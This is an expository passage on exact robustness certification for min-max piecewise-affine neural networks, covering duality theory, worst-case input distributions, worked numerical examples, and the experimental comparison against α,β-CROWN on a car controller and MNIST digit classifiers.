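which is linear in x_i and λ_i together. The same substitution turns any convex function into one that is jointly convex in the scaled point and the weight. To state this in general, and to write down the dual, one needs two standard constructions from convex analysis.

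### Perspectives and conjugates

The perspective of a convex function f is the function of x and t that equals

t f(x/t) for t > 0.

For example, the perspective of x² is x²/t, and the perspective of |x − 1| is |x − t|. For a fixed t, the region above the perspective's graph is the region above the graph of f, scaled by t.

The perspective t f(x/t) of a convex function f is jointly convex in x and t. If two points (x, t) and (x', t') with positive t and t' are averaged with weights θ and 1 − θ, the averaged scale is s = θt + (1 − θ)t'. Dividing the averaged x by s gives an average of x/t and x'/t' with weights θt/s and (1 − θ)t'/s. Because f is convex, its value at that point is at most the same average of f(x/t) and f(x'/t'), and multiplying by s gives the chord inequality for the perspective.

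The value at t = 0 must be defined carefully because most solutions include weights of zero. The correct value at (x, 0) is the smallest limit of t' f(x'/t') over all ways of letting (x', t') approach (x, 0). Zhen and colleagues give examples where two shortcuts from the literature fail. The first shortcut holds x fixed while t shrinks. If f is zero at 1 and infinite elsewhere, its perspective is zero along the ray x = t, but the shortcut gives an infinite value at the ray's endpoint, (0, 0). The second shortcut assigns zero to x = 0 and infinity to every other x. For f(x) = |x|, the perspective is |x| at every positive t, but the shortcut makes it infinite at t = 0 for every nonzero x. In both cases the resulting function is not closed, which means that a sequence of points can converge to a point whose value is higher than the limit of their values, so a minimum may not exist. From here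 on, t f(x/t) stands for the perspective with the correct value at t = 0.

The conjugate of f is

f*(y) = sup { y · x − f(x) : all x }.

Rearranging the definition of the conjugate gives f(x) ≥ y · x − f*(y) for every x. The right-hand side is the highest affine function with slope y that never exceeds f. If no such function exists, f*(y) is infinite. With y = 0, the bound is the constant −f*(0), which is the minimum of f over the whole space. The second piece of the running example, 2|x − 1| − 0.25, has the conjugate y + 0.25 for slopes between −2 and 2, and an infinite one for steeper slopes.

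### The finite program and its dual

With the scaled points x_i and one further variable η_i per piece, the adversary's problem becomes

minimise η₁ + … + η_m subject to

(1) λ₁ + … + λ_m = 1 and λ_i ≥ 0 for every i,
(2) λ_i g_i(x_i/λ_i) ≤ η_i for every i,
(3) λ_i c_k(x_i/λ_i) ≤ 0 for every i and k.

Line (1) ensures that the λ_i are probabilities. The left-hand side of line (2) is what the atom of piece i contributes to the expectation, and η_i is an upper bound on it. Since the objective improves as each η_i decreases, the two are equal at an optimum. Line (3) keeps the atoms in the attack set. If λ_i is positive, dividing by it gives c_k(x_i/λ_i) ≤ 0, which is the condition for x_i/λ_i to lie in X. Each function on the left-hand sides is affine or the perspective of a convex function, so the program is convex.

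Solving the program gives a worst-case input x_i/λ_i for each i with λ_i > 0. These points, with probabilities λ_i, form an optimal distribution, and by the argument above each attains p*. An index with λ_i = 0 yields no atom. If X is bounded, line (3) then forces x_i to be zero. For a norm ball, for example, the line becomes ‖x_i‖ ≤ 0. If X is unbounded, x_i could be a direction in which X extends indefinitely. It could then enter the program with no probability attached, and the solution would not describe a distribution.

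The dual program looks for a certificate:

maximise α subject to, for every i,

(4) g_i*(y_i) + ν_i1 c₁*(z_i1/ν_i1) + … + ν_iK c_K*(z_iK/ν_iK) ≤ −α,
(5) y_i + z_i1 + … + z_iK = 0 and ν_ik ≥ 0 for every k.

Here y_i is the slope of an affine function below piece i, and the vectors z_ik and numbers ν_ik bound that function from below on X. To check that every feasible α is a valid certificate, take any x in X. The definition of the conjugate gives

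g_i(x) ≥ y_i · x − g_i*(y_i).

Applied to c_k and multiplied by ν_ik, it also gives

z_ik · x ≤ ν_ik c_k(x) + ν_ik c_k*(z_ik/ν_ik) ≤ ν_ik c_k*(z_ik/ν_ik),

where the last step uses c_k(x) ≤ 0. By line (5) the vectors z_ik add up to −y_i, so adding these inequalities over k gives a lower bound on y_i · x. Together with line (4), it follows that g_i(x) ≥ α. This holds for every piece, so g(x) ≥ α on all of X.

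Solvers return approximate solutions, and the effect on the recovered inputs is easy to bound. Suppose the atoms lie in X and the expectation exceeds p* by at most δ. Then

λ_i( g(u_i) − p* ) ≤ δ for every atom u_i,

so the margin at u_i exceeds p* by at most δ/λ_i. A heavy atom is reliable, while a very light one may be an artefact of rounding. If δ is 10⁻⁸ and an atom has weight 10⁻⁹, the bound allows an excess of 10. At least one atom is always within δ of p*, because not all of them can lie above the average. Running the network on each recovered point finds it.

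### Primal worst equals dual best

The previous steps show that the adversary's finite problem has the value p*, but they do not establish whether the dual program has the same value or whether the two problems have optimal solutions. Anderson and colleagues take both results from Theorem 12 of Zhen and colleagues, which is based on a principle from robust optimisation.

Beck and Ben-Tal (2009), in *Duality in robust optimization*, studied convex programs with uncertain data. In the primal problem, the decision maker must do well under the worst possible data, while in the dual problem, the decision maker can choose the data along with the dual variables and so works under the best possible data. They showed that the two optimal values are equal under a Slater condition, a principle called "primal worst equals dual best".

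Certification is an instance of it. Consider again the problem of finding the largest α with α ≤ g(x) for every x in X. Since g is the minimum of the pieces, this means α ≤ g_i(x) for every i and every x in X, and one can regard x as uncertain data that may differ from one constraint to the next. Now fix one scenario, a list of points u₁, …, u_m. The problem shrinks to

maximise α subject to α ≤ g_i(u_i) for every i,

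which is a linear program with the dual

minimise λ₁g₁(u₁) + … + λ_m g_m(u_m) over probabilities λ_i.

The dual decision maker minimises this sum. If that decision maker can also choose the scenario, the minimisation includes the points u_i and becomes the adversary's problem with one atom per piece. The worst-case distribution is thus the "dual best" solution to the search for a certificate.

The dual best problem is not convex because it contains products of variables. Zhen and colleagues credit Gorissen and co-workers (2014) with showing that scaled variables remove this obstacle for robust linear programs, and Gorissen and den Hertog (2015) with extending the result to nonlinear convex programs. Both results assumed that the uncertain data come from a bounded set. Zhen and colleagues dropped that assumption because they handle distributions by adding the function values to the uncertain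 data, and these additional variables are unbounded. *A Unified Theory of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2023) is the journal version of their 2021 paper.

Theorem 12 covers distributions on a convex set that may also have to satisfy bounds on the expectations of given convex functions. Certification needs no such bounds. With −g as the loss, the theorem then concerns the lifted problem, its dual with one variable, the finite program (1)–(3) and the dual program (4)–(5). It has two parts:

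- If X is bounded and the dual program has a Slater point, all these problems have the same optimal value. The finite program has an optimal solution, and the distribution with probability λ_i at x_i/λ_i solves the lifted problem.
- If the finite program has a Slater point at which every λ_i is positive, all these problems again have the same optimal value, and the dual program has an optimal solution.

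The first part guarantees the attack, and the second guarantees the certificate. Both proofs use the two finite programs to bound p*, the value of the lifted problem. Every value that the dual program attains is a certificate and thus at most p*, while the adversary's problem with one atom per piece has value at least p*. It remains to show that the two finite programs have equal values and that the change to scaled points does not alter the value. The first claim follows from a Slater point in either program, by convex duality. The two proofs use different arguments for the second claim. When X is bounded, x_i is zero wherever λ_i is zero, so every solution of the program corresponds to an actual distribution. When there is a Slater point with positive weights, mixing a small share of it into any solution makes all weights positive, so dividing by them is valid.

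Both conditions are easy to check for an attack set. Zhen and colleagues prove that the Slater point in the first part exists whenever X is bounded and some α strictly satisfies the constraints of the one-variable dual. Any α below the minimum of g does so, so it is enough for X to be bounded. The second part requires a point of X at which every nonlinear c_k is negative. Placing all m atoms at that point with weight 1/m each, and making the η_i large enough, gives the required Slater point. A norm ball of positive radius satisfies both conditions because it is bounded and its centre lies strictly inside. For a bounded polyhedron, any point of X works, because Slater's condition requires strict inequality only for nonlinear constraints.

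Without an interior point, a certificate for the exact minimum may not exist. Let g(x) = x, and let X be the single point 0, described by x² ≤ 0. The finite program gives the correct minimum, 0. The conjugate of x² is z²/4, and g*(y) is finite only at y = 1, where it is 0. Line (5) therefore requires z = −1, and line (4) becomes α ≤ −1/(4ν). A large enough ν gives certificates such as −0.01 or −0.0001, but no feasible solution reaches 0.

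Older proofs of strong duality for such problems use a general theory of programs with infinitely many variables. According to Zhen and colleagues, applying that theory usually requires checking that the bounds on the expectations lie in the interior of a cone generated by all nonnegative measures, and this cone rarely has an explicit description. Their conditions cover fewer functions, but a solver can check them because they refer only to finite programs. Their approach also produces the finite program itself, which the general theory does not.

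### Formulas for balls, polyhedra and pieces

To put the two programs into a solver, one must replace the perspectives and conjugates with explicit expressions. The perspective of a piece follows from the definition, because multiplying a maximum by a positive t multiplies every entry:

t g_i(x/t) = max_j ( a_ij · x + b_ij t ).

The same expression holds at t = 0, so constraint (2) splits into n linear inequalities, a_ij · x_i + b_ij λ_i ≤ η_i.

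For a norm ball, c(x) = ‖x − x̄‖ − ε has the perspective ‖x − t x̄‖ − εt, and constraint (3) becomes

‖x_i − λ_i x̄‖ ≤ ελ_i.

This is the original ball with both its centre and its radius multiplied by the weight.

The conjugate of c involves the dual norm ‖z‖_*, the largest value of z · x over all x with ‖x‖ ≤ 1. When the norm is the largest absolute coordinate, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute coordinates. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. Writing

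z · x − c(x) = z · x̄ + ε + [ z · (x − x̄) − ‖x − x̄‖ ],

one sees that the bracket is never positive if ‖z‖_* ≤ 1, and is zero at x = x̄. If ‖z‖_* > 1, some direction makes the bracket grow without limit. Hence c*(z) is z · x̄ + ε when ‖z‖_* ≤ 1 and infinite otherwise. The perspective of the conjugate, which the dual program uses, is z · x̄ + εν when ‖z‖_* ≤ ν and infinite otherwise.

For a polyhedron, each constraint is affine, c_k(x) = ψ_k · x + ω_k, and its perspective is ψ_k · x + ω_k t. The conjugate of c_k is −ω_k at z = ψ_k and infinite elsewhere, so its term in the dual program is −ω_k ν, subject to z = νψ_k.

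The whole program is a linear program for a polyhedron or a ball in the largest-coordinate norm, and a second-order cone program for a Euclidean ball. Standard solvers exist for both. For 784 pixels and 15 pieces of 15 affine functions each, the linear program has 11,790 variables and 23,760 inequalities, while the crude grid has 10²³⁶ weights.

The conjugate of a piece takes more work. In one dimension a formula is easy to write down. In higher dimensions, Anderson and colleagues point out that a closed form would require listing all the corners of a polyhedron, an NP-hard problem in general. They avoid this by finding conditions equivalent to the inequality g_i*(y) ≤ h, which is all that the dual program needs. Their Theorem 3 assumes that no affine function in the piece is redundant, meaning that each one attains the maximum somewhere. It states that g_i*(y) ≤ h holds exactly when y is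 a weighted average of the slopes a_i1, …, a_in and, for each j, there are nonnegative numbers ν_j1, …, ν_jn with

y − a_ij + Σ_l ν_jl ( a_ij − a_il ) = 0,
−b_ij + Σ_l ν_jl ( b_ij − b_il ) ≤ h.

The proof divides the space into n regions, one for each affine function, where that function is the largest. On region j, the supremum in the definition of the conjugate is a linear program, and the ν_jl are its dual variables. The assumption guarantees that no region is empty. To enforce it, one solves a small linear program for each affine function and deletes the functions that never attain the maximum. Deleting them does not change the network's outputs.

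A shorter formula comes from applying duality once to the whole piece. The conjugate is the value of the linear program

maximise y · x − s subject to a_ij · x + b_ij ≤ s for every j.

This program always has a feasible point, since s can be as large as one likes. Its value therefore equals that of its dual:

g_i*(y) = min { −Σ_j θ_j b_ij : θ_j ≥ 0, Σ_j θ_j = 1, Σ_j θ_j a_ij = y },

with the value infinity if no weights θ produce the slope y. The derivation does not need the assumption about redundant functions. Anderson and colleagues prove one half of the formula on the way to their theorem, when they show that g_i*(y) is at most −Σ_j θ_j b_ij for any such weights.

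The two descriptions are equivalent. If weights θ satisfy the short conditions, one can use them as the numbers ν_j1, …, ν_jn for every j, making the theorem's n separate lists identical. The first condition of Theorem 3 then holds automatically, and the second reduces to −Σ_l θ_l b_il ≤ h. For 15 pieces of 15 functions, the short version adds 225 variables to the dual program, compared with 3,600 for the theorem's version.

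With the short formula, the dual program for a norm ball simplifies to

maximise α subject to, for every i,

α ≤ Σ_j θ_ij ( a_ij · x̄ + b_ij ) − ε ‖ Σ_j θ_ij a_ij ‖_*,

where θ_i1, …, θ_in are nonnegative and sum to one. The right-hand side has a direct meaning. Average the affine functions of piece i with the weights θ_ij. The average is an affine function that nowhere exceeds the piece, since no average exceeds the largest of its terms. Its value at the centre of the ball, minus the radius times the dual norm of its slope, is its minimum on the ball.

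Any weights that are nonnegative and sum to one give a valid bound. A solver that stops early or contains a bug can make the certificate loose, but anyone with the weights and the network can recompute the bound by multiplication and addition. If they round carefully, the proof of robustness does not depend on the solver being correct.

### The running example solved

On the ball with centre −0.25 and radius 1.25, the finite program for the running example is

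minimise η₁ + η₂ subject to

λ₁ + λ₂ = 1, λ₁ ≥ 0, λ₂ ≥ 0,
x₁ + 1.5λ₁ ≤ η₁ and −x₁ − 0.5λ₁ ≤ η₁,
2x₂ − 2.25λ₂ ≤ η₂ and 1.75λ₂ − 2x₂ ≤ η₂,
−1.5λ₁ ≤ x₁ ≤ λ₁ and −1.5λ₂ ≤ x₂ ≤ λ₂.

Adding the two inequalities in the second line and halving the result eliminates x₁ and leaves η₁ ≥ 0.5λ₁. The third line similarly gives η₂ ≥ −0.25λ₂. The objective is therefore at least

0.5λ₁ − 0.25λ₂ = 0.5 − 0.75λ₂,

and since λ₂ is at most 1, it can't fall below −0.25. To reach that value, λ₂ must be 1 and η₂ must be −0.25, and the third line then allows only x₂ = 1. The solution is λ = (0, 1), with x₁ = η₁ = 0. The only atom is x₂/λ₂ = 1, so the worst-case input is x = 1 and its margin is −0.25.

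The same averages give the certificate. With weights ½ and ½, the two affine functions of the first piece average to the constant 0.5, and those of the second piece average to −0.25. Each average is a lower bound on its piece, so g is at least −0.25 everywhere. In terms of conjugates, g₁*(0) = −0.5 and g₂*(0) = 0.25. The certificate is tight because the margin at x = 1 equals −0.25.

Equal weights are only one of the solutions here. The worst-case input is at the bottom of the second valley, which is also the end of the interval. The single function 1.75 − 2x has its minimum on the interval, −0.25, at the same point.

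On a smaller ball the weights have to change. With radius 1, the interval runs from −1.25 to 0.75, and the bottom of the second valley lies outside it. The finite program again has λ = (0, 1), but now with x₂ = 0.75 and a margin of 0.25. Equal weights on the second piece would still give the bound −0.25, which is valid but too low to prove robustness. Putting all the weight on 1.75 − 2x gives

−2 · (−0.25) + 1.75 − 1 · 2 = 0.25,

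while the first piece keeps its bound of 0.5. The certificate is therefore 0.25, which proves that no input within distance 1 of the centre has a negative margin. As the radius ε grows from 1, the worst-case input stays at the right-hand end of the interval, where the margin is 2.25 − 2ε, until the end reaches the bottom of the valley at ε = 1.25. The margin is zero at ε = 1.125, the largest radius at which the network is robust.

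## What the search over distributions adds to one linear program per piece

In the worked example, the optimal distribution was a point mass at the minimum of the second piece, and a linear program restricted to that piece would have found the same point. The same holds whenever the adversary's only restriction is to stay in the attack set X.

### The finite program separates

The following derivation is not in the paper by Anderson and colleagues, but it is short enough to check by hand. When X is bounded, substituting x_i = λ_i u_i turns the finite program (1)–(3) back into the adversary's problem with one atom per piece:

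minimise λ₁g₁(u₁) + … + λ_m g_m(u_m)

over probabilities λ_i and points u_i of X. No constraint links one u_i to another or to the weights. Whatever the weights are, the best u_i is therefore a minimiser of g_i over X. If v_i is the minimum of g_i, it remains to minimise λ₁v₁ + … + λ_m v_m. This is an average of m fixed numbers, and it can't be lower than the smallest of them. Hence

p* = min{ v₁, …, v_m },

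and putting all the weight on a piece with the lowest v_i is optimal.

The same formula follows without distributions. Since g is the minimum of its pieces, computing p* means minimising g_i(x) over both x and i, in either order. Solving m convex programs, one per piece, and keeping the lowest result gives the exact worst-case margin and an input that attains it. This assumes that X is nonempty, closed and bounded, so that every piece attains its minimum, but it doesn't require a Slater point, a conjugate or a duality theorem.

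For a ball in the largest-coordinate norm, the program for piece i is

minimise t subject to
a_ij · x + b_ij ≤ t for every j,
x̄_k − ε ≤ x_k ≤ x̄_k + ε for every coordinate k.

With 784 pixels and 15 pieces of 15 affine functions each, there are 15 linear programs, each with 785 variables and 1,583 inequalities. The finite program combines the same constraints into one problem, and only the requirement that the weights sum to one connects its 15 blocks.

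Solving the programs separately has some practical advantages. They can run in parallel, and each returns an input directly, without dividing by a weight that may be close to zero. If any program has a negative minimum, the network is not robust and the remaining programs need not be solved. Even when the goal is to find p*, a rough lower bound can rule out a piece. Once the second piece of the running example has given −0.25, the first needs no optimisation, because one of its affine functions, x + 1.5, is never below zero on the interval.

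The min-max form also deals with local minima before any lift to distributions. Suppose x is a local minimum of g on X, and g_i is a piece that equals g at x. Since g_i is never below g, x is also a local minimum of g_i, and since g_i is convex, x is a global minimum of g_i on X. Solving the m programs therefore gives the margin at every local minimum of g, and there are at most m different values. The exact answer in polynomial time comes from having g as a list of convex pieces, not from the search over distributions.

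### The integer variable and the convex envelope

Anderson and colleagues considered two more direct approaches before choosing the lift. One is to minimise t over x, t and the index i, subject to a_ij · x + b_ij ≤ t for every j. They describe this as inefficient in general because i is an integer variable.

The integer variable in the direct form of the min-max problem is little reason to avoid that form. It is a single variable with m possible values, and trying them all means solving the m programs above. If m is too large for that, the finite program is also too large to write down, because it contains a separate copy of x for each value. Integer variables make a problem hard to solve when there are many of them, because their combinations multiply. A mixed-integer model of an ordinary ReLU network, for example, typically has one binary variable for each neuron whose input can change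 sign on the attack set, and 100 such neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

The other approach is to minimise the convex envelope of g, the largest convex function on X that never exceeds g. The envelope has the same minimum as g because the constant p* is a convex function that never exceeds g. *Unique Minimizers and the Representation of Convex Envelopes* (2021) uses this fact in much more general spaces. At a point x, the envelope equals the lowest expected margin among distributions on X with mean x. Adding the constraint x₁ + … + x_m = x to the finite program therefore computes the envelope at x.

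According to Anderson and colleagues, the envelope problem agrees with their finite program on the relative interior of its feasible set, but it is difficult to find conditions that guarantee agreement on the whole set. When the set is unbounded, distributions may approach the envelope's value without attaining it. With the pieces |x| and 1 on the whole real line, for example, a distribution with probability 1/K at 5K and the rest at 0 has mean 5 and an expected margin of 1/K. As K grows, the expected margin approaches zero, which is the value of the envelope at 5. No distribution with mean 5 attains that value, because an expected margin of zero would require all the probability to be at 0.

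If X is closed and bounded, probability can't escape to infinity in this way. At every point of X, including the boundary, some distribution then attains the envelope's value, and the merging argument reduces that distribution to one atom per piece. The theorem that Anderson and colleagues use for the worst-case input assumes that X is bounded, so the difficulty doesn't arise in their setting.

A better reason to avoid the envelope is that its minimiser may not be an attack. Like the mean of an optimal distribution, the minimiser can lie between two equally bad inputs, where the margin is higher. The finite program avoids this problem by returning the atoms separately, but the m linear programs avoid it too.

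### What remains of the dual and the general theory

The distributional form has a single dual, in which one number α bounds all the pieces. But the constraints for different pieces share only α, so the dual separates too. Its optimal value is the smallest of m lower bounds, one from the dual of each piece's program. Collecting the weights θ_ij from these m duals gives the same certificate.

A single dual is more useful when a decision has yet to be made. Zhen and colleagues point out that their reformulations can be built into a larger problem that also minimises over decision variables, so that the decision maker's minimisation and the dual's minimisation form one program. Certifying a network that is already trained involves no such decision.

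Anderson and colleagues remark that their method also covers other convex pieces and other convex attack sets, provided one can compute the necessary conjugates and perspectives. Solving one program per piece extends at least as far, since minimising g_i over X requires neither. The search over distributions does add the ability to handle moment constraints on the distribution, which Anderson and colleagues mention as a way to model "distributional attacks".

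### When the optimum needs two atoms

A moment constraint limits the expectation of a given function h, for example E_μ[h(x)] ≤ r. If h is convex, the adversary still needs at most one atom per piece, because merging points into their mean can't increase the expectation of h. In the finite program, the constraint becomes

λ₁h(x₁/λ₁) + … + λ_m h(x_m/λ_m) ≤ r.

Every piece appears in this inequality. An atom with a large value of h leaves less room for the others, so one can no longer choose the best point for each piece independently.

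Suppose that an adversary adds random noise to the input of the running example, and that the noise must average zero. The mean of the distribution must then be the centre of the attack set, −0.25. The only point mass with this mean leaves the input unchanged, with a margin of 1.25. The finite program now has the extra constraint x₁ + x₂ = −0.25, and its solution is

λ = (5/8, 3/8), x₁ = −5/8, x₂ = 3/8.

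The atoms are −1 and 1, and the expected margin is (5/8)(0.5) + (3/8)(−0.25) = 7/32, or about 0.22.

To check that this is optimal, consider the affine function

s(x) = 1/8 − 3x/8.

The line s is a weighted average of the two functions in the first piece, with weights 5/16 on x + 1.5 and 11/16 on −x − 0.5. It is also a weighted average of the two in the second piece, with weights 13/32 on 2x − 2.25 and 19/32 on 1.75 − 2x, so it never exceeds g. Under any distribution with mean −0.25, the expectation of g is therefore at least that of s, which is s(−0.25) = 7/32. On the attack set, s equals g only at −1 and 1, and the mean determines how much probability goes on each, so the two-atom distribution is the only optimum. With the moment constraint, the certificate is a sloping line below g instead of a constant.

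The atoms no longer have equal margins. The margin at −1 is 0.5, so that atom is not a worst-case input. It balances the mean, which lets the adversary put probability on 1. The earlier result that every atom attains p* does not hold here because the point mass at the worst-case input is no longer allowed.

The expected margin can also be a misleading measure of damage. It is positive here, although three in eight noisy inputs cause an error. An adversary who wants as many errors as possible should maximise the probability that the margin is at most zero. This objective fits the theory of Zhen and colleagues, which allows pieces with infinite values. One piece is zero on all of X. For each g_i, another piece equals −1 where g_i is at most zero and infinity elsewhere. The pieces are all convex, and their minimum is −1 exactly where the margin is at most zero.

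In the example, the margin is at most zero for x between 0.875 and 1. The distribution with probability 10/19 at 0.875 and 9/19 at −1.5 has mean −0.25, and almost 53 per cent of its noisy inputs have a margin of zero. No distribution on the attack set with the same mean gives a higher probability of a margin of at most zero. This follows from Markov's inequality, because x + 1.5 is never negative on the attack set, has mean 1.25, and is at least 2.375 wherever the margin is at most zero. Such inputs therefore have probability at most 1.25/2.375 = 10/19.

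With J moment constraints, the adversary needs at most J + 1 atoms. If we fix the m points of an optimal solution and optimise only the weights, we get a linear program with J + 1 constraints apart from nonnegativity, which has an optimal solution with at most J + 1 positive weights. Fixing the mean of d coordinates may require d + 1 atoms, while a problem without moment constraints needs only one. Zhen and colleagues report that Han and co-workers (2015) used a general version of this result, the Richter–Rogosinski theorem, to derive a similar finite reduction.

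A limit on the mean distance E_μ[‖x − x̄‖] is another moment constraint, and extending it from a single input to a whole data set gives a transport budget.

### Moment relaxations and completely positive programs

Other fields use the same lift. *Optimization on linear matrix inequalities for polynomial systems control* (2013) uses it to minimise polynomials, with the same short proof that the optimal value doesn't change. *GloptiPoly 3* (2007), which describes software for such problems, notes that the linear reformulation is generally unhelpful by itself, because computers have no efficient way to represent measures. *A survey of semidefinite programming approaches to the generalized problem of moments* (de Klerk and Laurent, 2018) treats polynomial optimisation and DRO as applications of one general problem, which optimises a linear function of a measure under moment conditions. The methods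 differ in how they represent the measure, and the min-max method uses a list of m weighted atoms.

Lasserre's hierarchy, introduced in 2001, uses moments, which are the expectations of products of the variables up to some degree. To minimise (x² − 1)² over the real line, let y₂ and y₄ be the expectations of x² and x⁴ under a distribution over x. The expected objective is y₄ − 2y₂ + 1, which is linear in the moments. Since y₄ is at least y₂², the expected objective is at least (y₂ − 1)², and its minimum is zero at y₂ = y₄ = 1. With these moments, x² equals 1 with certainty, so the distribution can put probability only on −1 and 1.

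For larger problems, the hierarchy requires a matrix of moments to be positive semidefinite, as the matrix of any real distribution is. *Global Extendability of Local Atoms in Sparse Moment Relaxations* (Sun, 2026) reviews the main results. The relaxations give lower bounds that never decrease as the order rises, and these bounds converge to the minimum under a boundedness condition. If the rank of the optimal moment matrix stops growing from one suitable degree to the next, a condition called flat truncation, the moments belong to a distribution with finitely many atoms, each of which is a global minimiser.

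This approach can handle a ReLU network without converting it to min-max form, because x = max{0, v} is equivalent to the polynomial conditions x ≥ 0, x ≥ v and x(x − v) = 0. But the matrices grow quickly. At order 2, the moment matrix for 784 variables has 308,505 rows, even without variables for the neurons. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (2020) applied the hierarchy to a related problem, bounding how fast a network's output can change.

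Exactness at a low order requires special structure. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) proves it for networks with one hidden layer under two conditions. Each undecided neuron, meaning one whose input can change sign on the attack set, must share inputs with at most one other undecided neuron, and each pair that shares inputs must satisfy a further condition. A fully connected layer with three undecided neurons violates the first condition.

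Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, give an exact convex program for any ReLU network on a bounded polyhedron. They split each neuron's input into a positive and a negative part, both nonnegative, whose product must be zero. The program's variable is a matrix of first and second moments of these parts. The matrix must be completely positive, meaning it is a sum of products vvᵀ with nonnegative vectors v, which play the role of atoms. Because the vectors' entries are nonnegative, the expected product of the two parts can be zero only if the product is zero in every atom, so each atom represents a valid pass through the network.

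All the constraints except complete positivity are linear, so the NP-hardness of verification comes entirely from that constraint. The usual relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite with nonnegative entries. Individual atoms may then violate constraints that hold on average. Brown and colleagues tested this relaxation on 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons. It was often exact, and its median gap was orders of magnitude smaller than those of three earlier semidefinite relaxations. Without the nonnegativity requirement, the bounds were typically useless, with relative errors between 243 and 51,000.

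## The experiments and the comparison with other exact methods

Anderson and colleagues tested their certificates on a car controller and a classifier for handwritten digits. In both cases they trained a min-max model from scratch rather than converting an existing ReLU network.

### A controller that must brake

Two vehicles approach an intersection at the origin. One drives east at constant speed, and the other, which the model controls, drives north. The state consists of four numbers, the position and speed of each vehicle. A vehicle counts as in the intersection while it is within 0.75 of the origin.

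The model is a min-max function π with ten pieces of ten affine functions each, or 500 parameters. The car's acceleration is −π, clipped to the range from −1 to 1, so the car brakes when π is positive. The team wrote an expert policy by hand, generated 500 trajectories with it, and trained π to imitate its accelerations. The expert policy stops the car 0.1 units before the intersection, waits until the tail of the other vehicle is 0.1 units past it, and then accelerates as hard as possible.

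The attack set is a box of traffic situations instead of a small ball around one input:

| Vehicle | Position | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Eastbound | −2.9 to 0.75 | 0.6 to 2.4 |
| Controlled | −2.9 to −0.75 | 0.1 to 1.9 |

In all these states, the eastbound vehicle is approaching the intersection or inside it, and the controlled car has not yet entered. The minimum of π over the box was positive, which proves that the controller brakes in every such state. Ten linear programs with five variables each would give the same proof. The team also fixed the position and speed of the controlled car and computed the weakest braking over all states of the eastbound vehicle. This guaranteed minimum braking was heavier when the controlled car was closer to the intersection or moving faster.

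A car that brakes in every state may still not stop in time. Suppose it is at position −2 with speed 1.9, a state in the box. At the maximum deceleration of 1 it needs 1.9²/2, or about 1.8 units, to stop, so it comes to rest at about −0.2, inside the intersection. Ruling out collisions requires following the car and its controller together through time, whereas the braking certificate concerns the network alone. In the 2026 report of ARCH-COMP, a competition for tools that verify control systems, Sasaki and co-authors call specifications for the network alone open-loop and those for the behaviour of the whole system closed-loop.

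### Telling a 3 from an 8

The second experiment uses images of handwritten 3s and 8s from MNIST, a standard dataset. The margin function is positive when the model classifies an image as a 3, and only images of a 3 receive certificates. The attack set contains all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε.

The min-max model has 15 pieces of 15 affine functions each. For comparison, the team trained an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons and certified it with α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. They chose the smallest size at which the network classified unaltered images about as accurately as the min-max model. The min-max model still has more than twice as many parameters, about 177,000 against 79,000.

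Both models went through adversarial training, in which the training images are attacked versions of the originals. Over the first 20 of 60 passes through the data, the attack radius grew from 0.001 to 0.05 for the min-max model and to 0.3 for the ReLU network.

Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images for which the verifier proves that no attack of that size succeeds. The min-max model had higher certified accuracy at the radii tested. Each certificate took 0.48 seconds on average, compared with 3.67 seconds for α,β-CROWN on the ReLU network.

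Because their certificates were fast, Anderson and colleagues used binary search to find the largest certifiable radius for each image. Ten steps narrow the range by a factor of about 1,000 and take about five seconds. The min-max form allows a more direct calculation, which they did not use. The nearest input with a margin of at most zero lies in one of the polyhedra

{ x : a_ij · x + b_ij ≤ 0 for every j },

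one for each piece i. Finding the distance from the image to each polyhedron is a linear program, and the smallest of the 15 distances is the radius. In the running example, the second piece is at most zero between 0.875 and 1.125, and the first is never that low. The distance from the centre, −0.25, is 1.125, which agrees with the radius found earlier.

### What the comparison measures

α,β-CROWN is a complete verifier, so with enough time it finds either a proof or a counterexample. When a complete verifier finishes on every image, the certified accuracy is simply the share of images on which the network is robust. The higher curve for the min-max model is therefore no evidence that its certificates are tighter, except on any images where α,β-CROWN ran out of time. It is evidence that the min-max model was more robust.

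The experiment does not show why one model was more robust than the other. The two models differ in architecture, number of parameters and training radius, and Anderson and colleagues report no run with equal radii. The baseline's adversarial training may also have put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, because networks trained this way are generally hard to verify, according to Melis and colleagues. Certified training, which minimises a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss, produces networks that are easier to verify but often less accurate. A ReLU network trained with this method would have been a natural second baseline, since min-max training also restricts the model to make certification easier.

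The running times are also hard to interpret. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, measured how long each tool takes on trivial networks and treated the shortest time as start-up overhead, which was 6.0 seconds for α,β-CROWN. The hardware and tool version differed from those of 2023, but an average of 3.67 seconds may well include a large fixed overhead. The experiment also used only one model size per method, so it can't show how the times grow with model size. Anderson and colleagues say they left a fuller analysis of expressive power and computational requirements for later work.

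A cleaner test would give both methods the same network. A min-max model is easy to write as a ReLU network, which α,β-CROWN can then verify. One benchmark in the 2025 competition comes close to this test. It uses two-level lattice networks, which are also built from minima and maxima of affine functions, written as ordinary ReLU networks with 17,000 to 67 million parameters. α,β-CROWN and four other tools solved all 32 instances. However, these networks have only two inputs, and no verifier designed for lattice networks took part, so the results do not show which kind of method is faster. Anderson and colleagues believed that they were the first to use min-max representations for robustness certification, but Kaulen and colleagues cite a fast verifier for lattice networks that Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry published in 2022.

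Certifying only the 3s is also an important restriction. For an image of an 8, the safe outputs are negative, so a certificate requires the maximum of g over the attack set, and this problem does not split into one convex program per piece.

Maximising g is NP-hard, even when its min-max form is given. This follows by a reduction from 3-SAT in which g has one piece for each clause. A variable x_k in the clause contributes the function x_k − 1, and a negated variable contributes −x_k. On the unit cube these functions are never positive, and each is zero only where its literal is true. The maximum of g over the cube is therefore zero if some assignment satisfies every clause, and negative otherwise.

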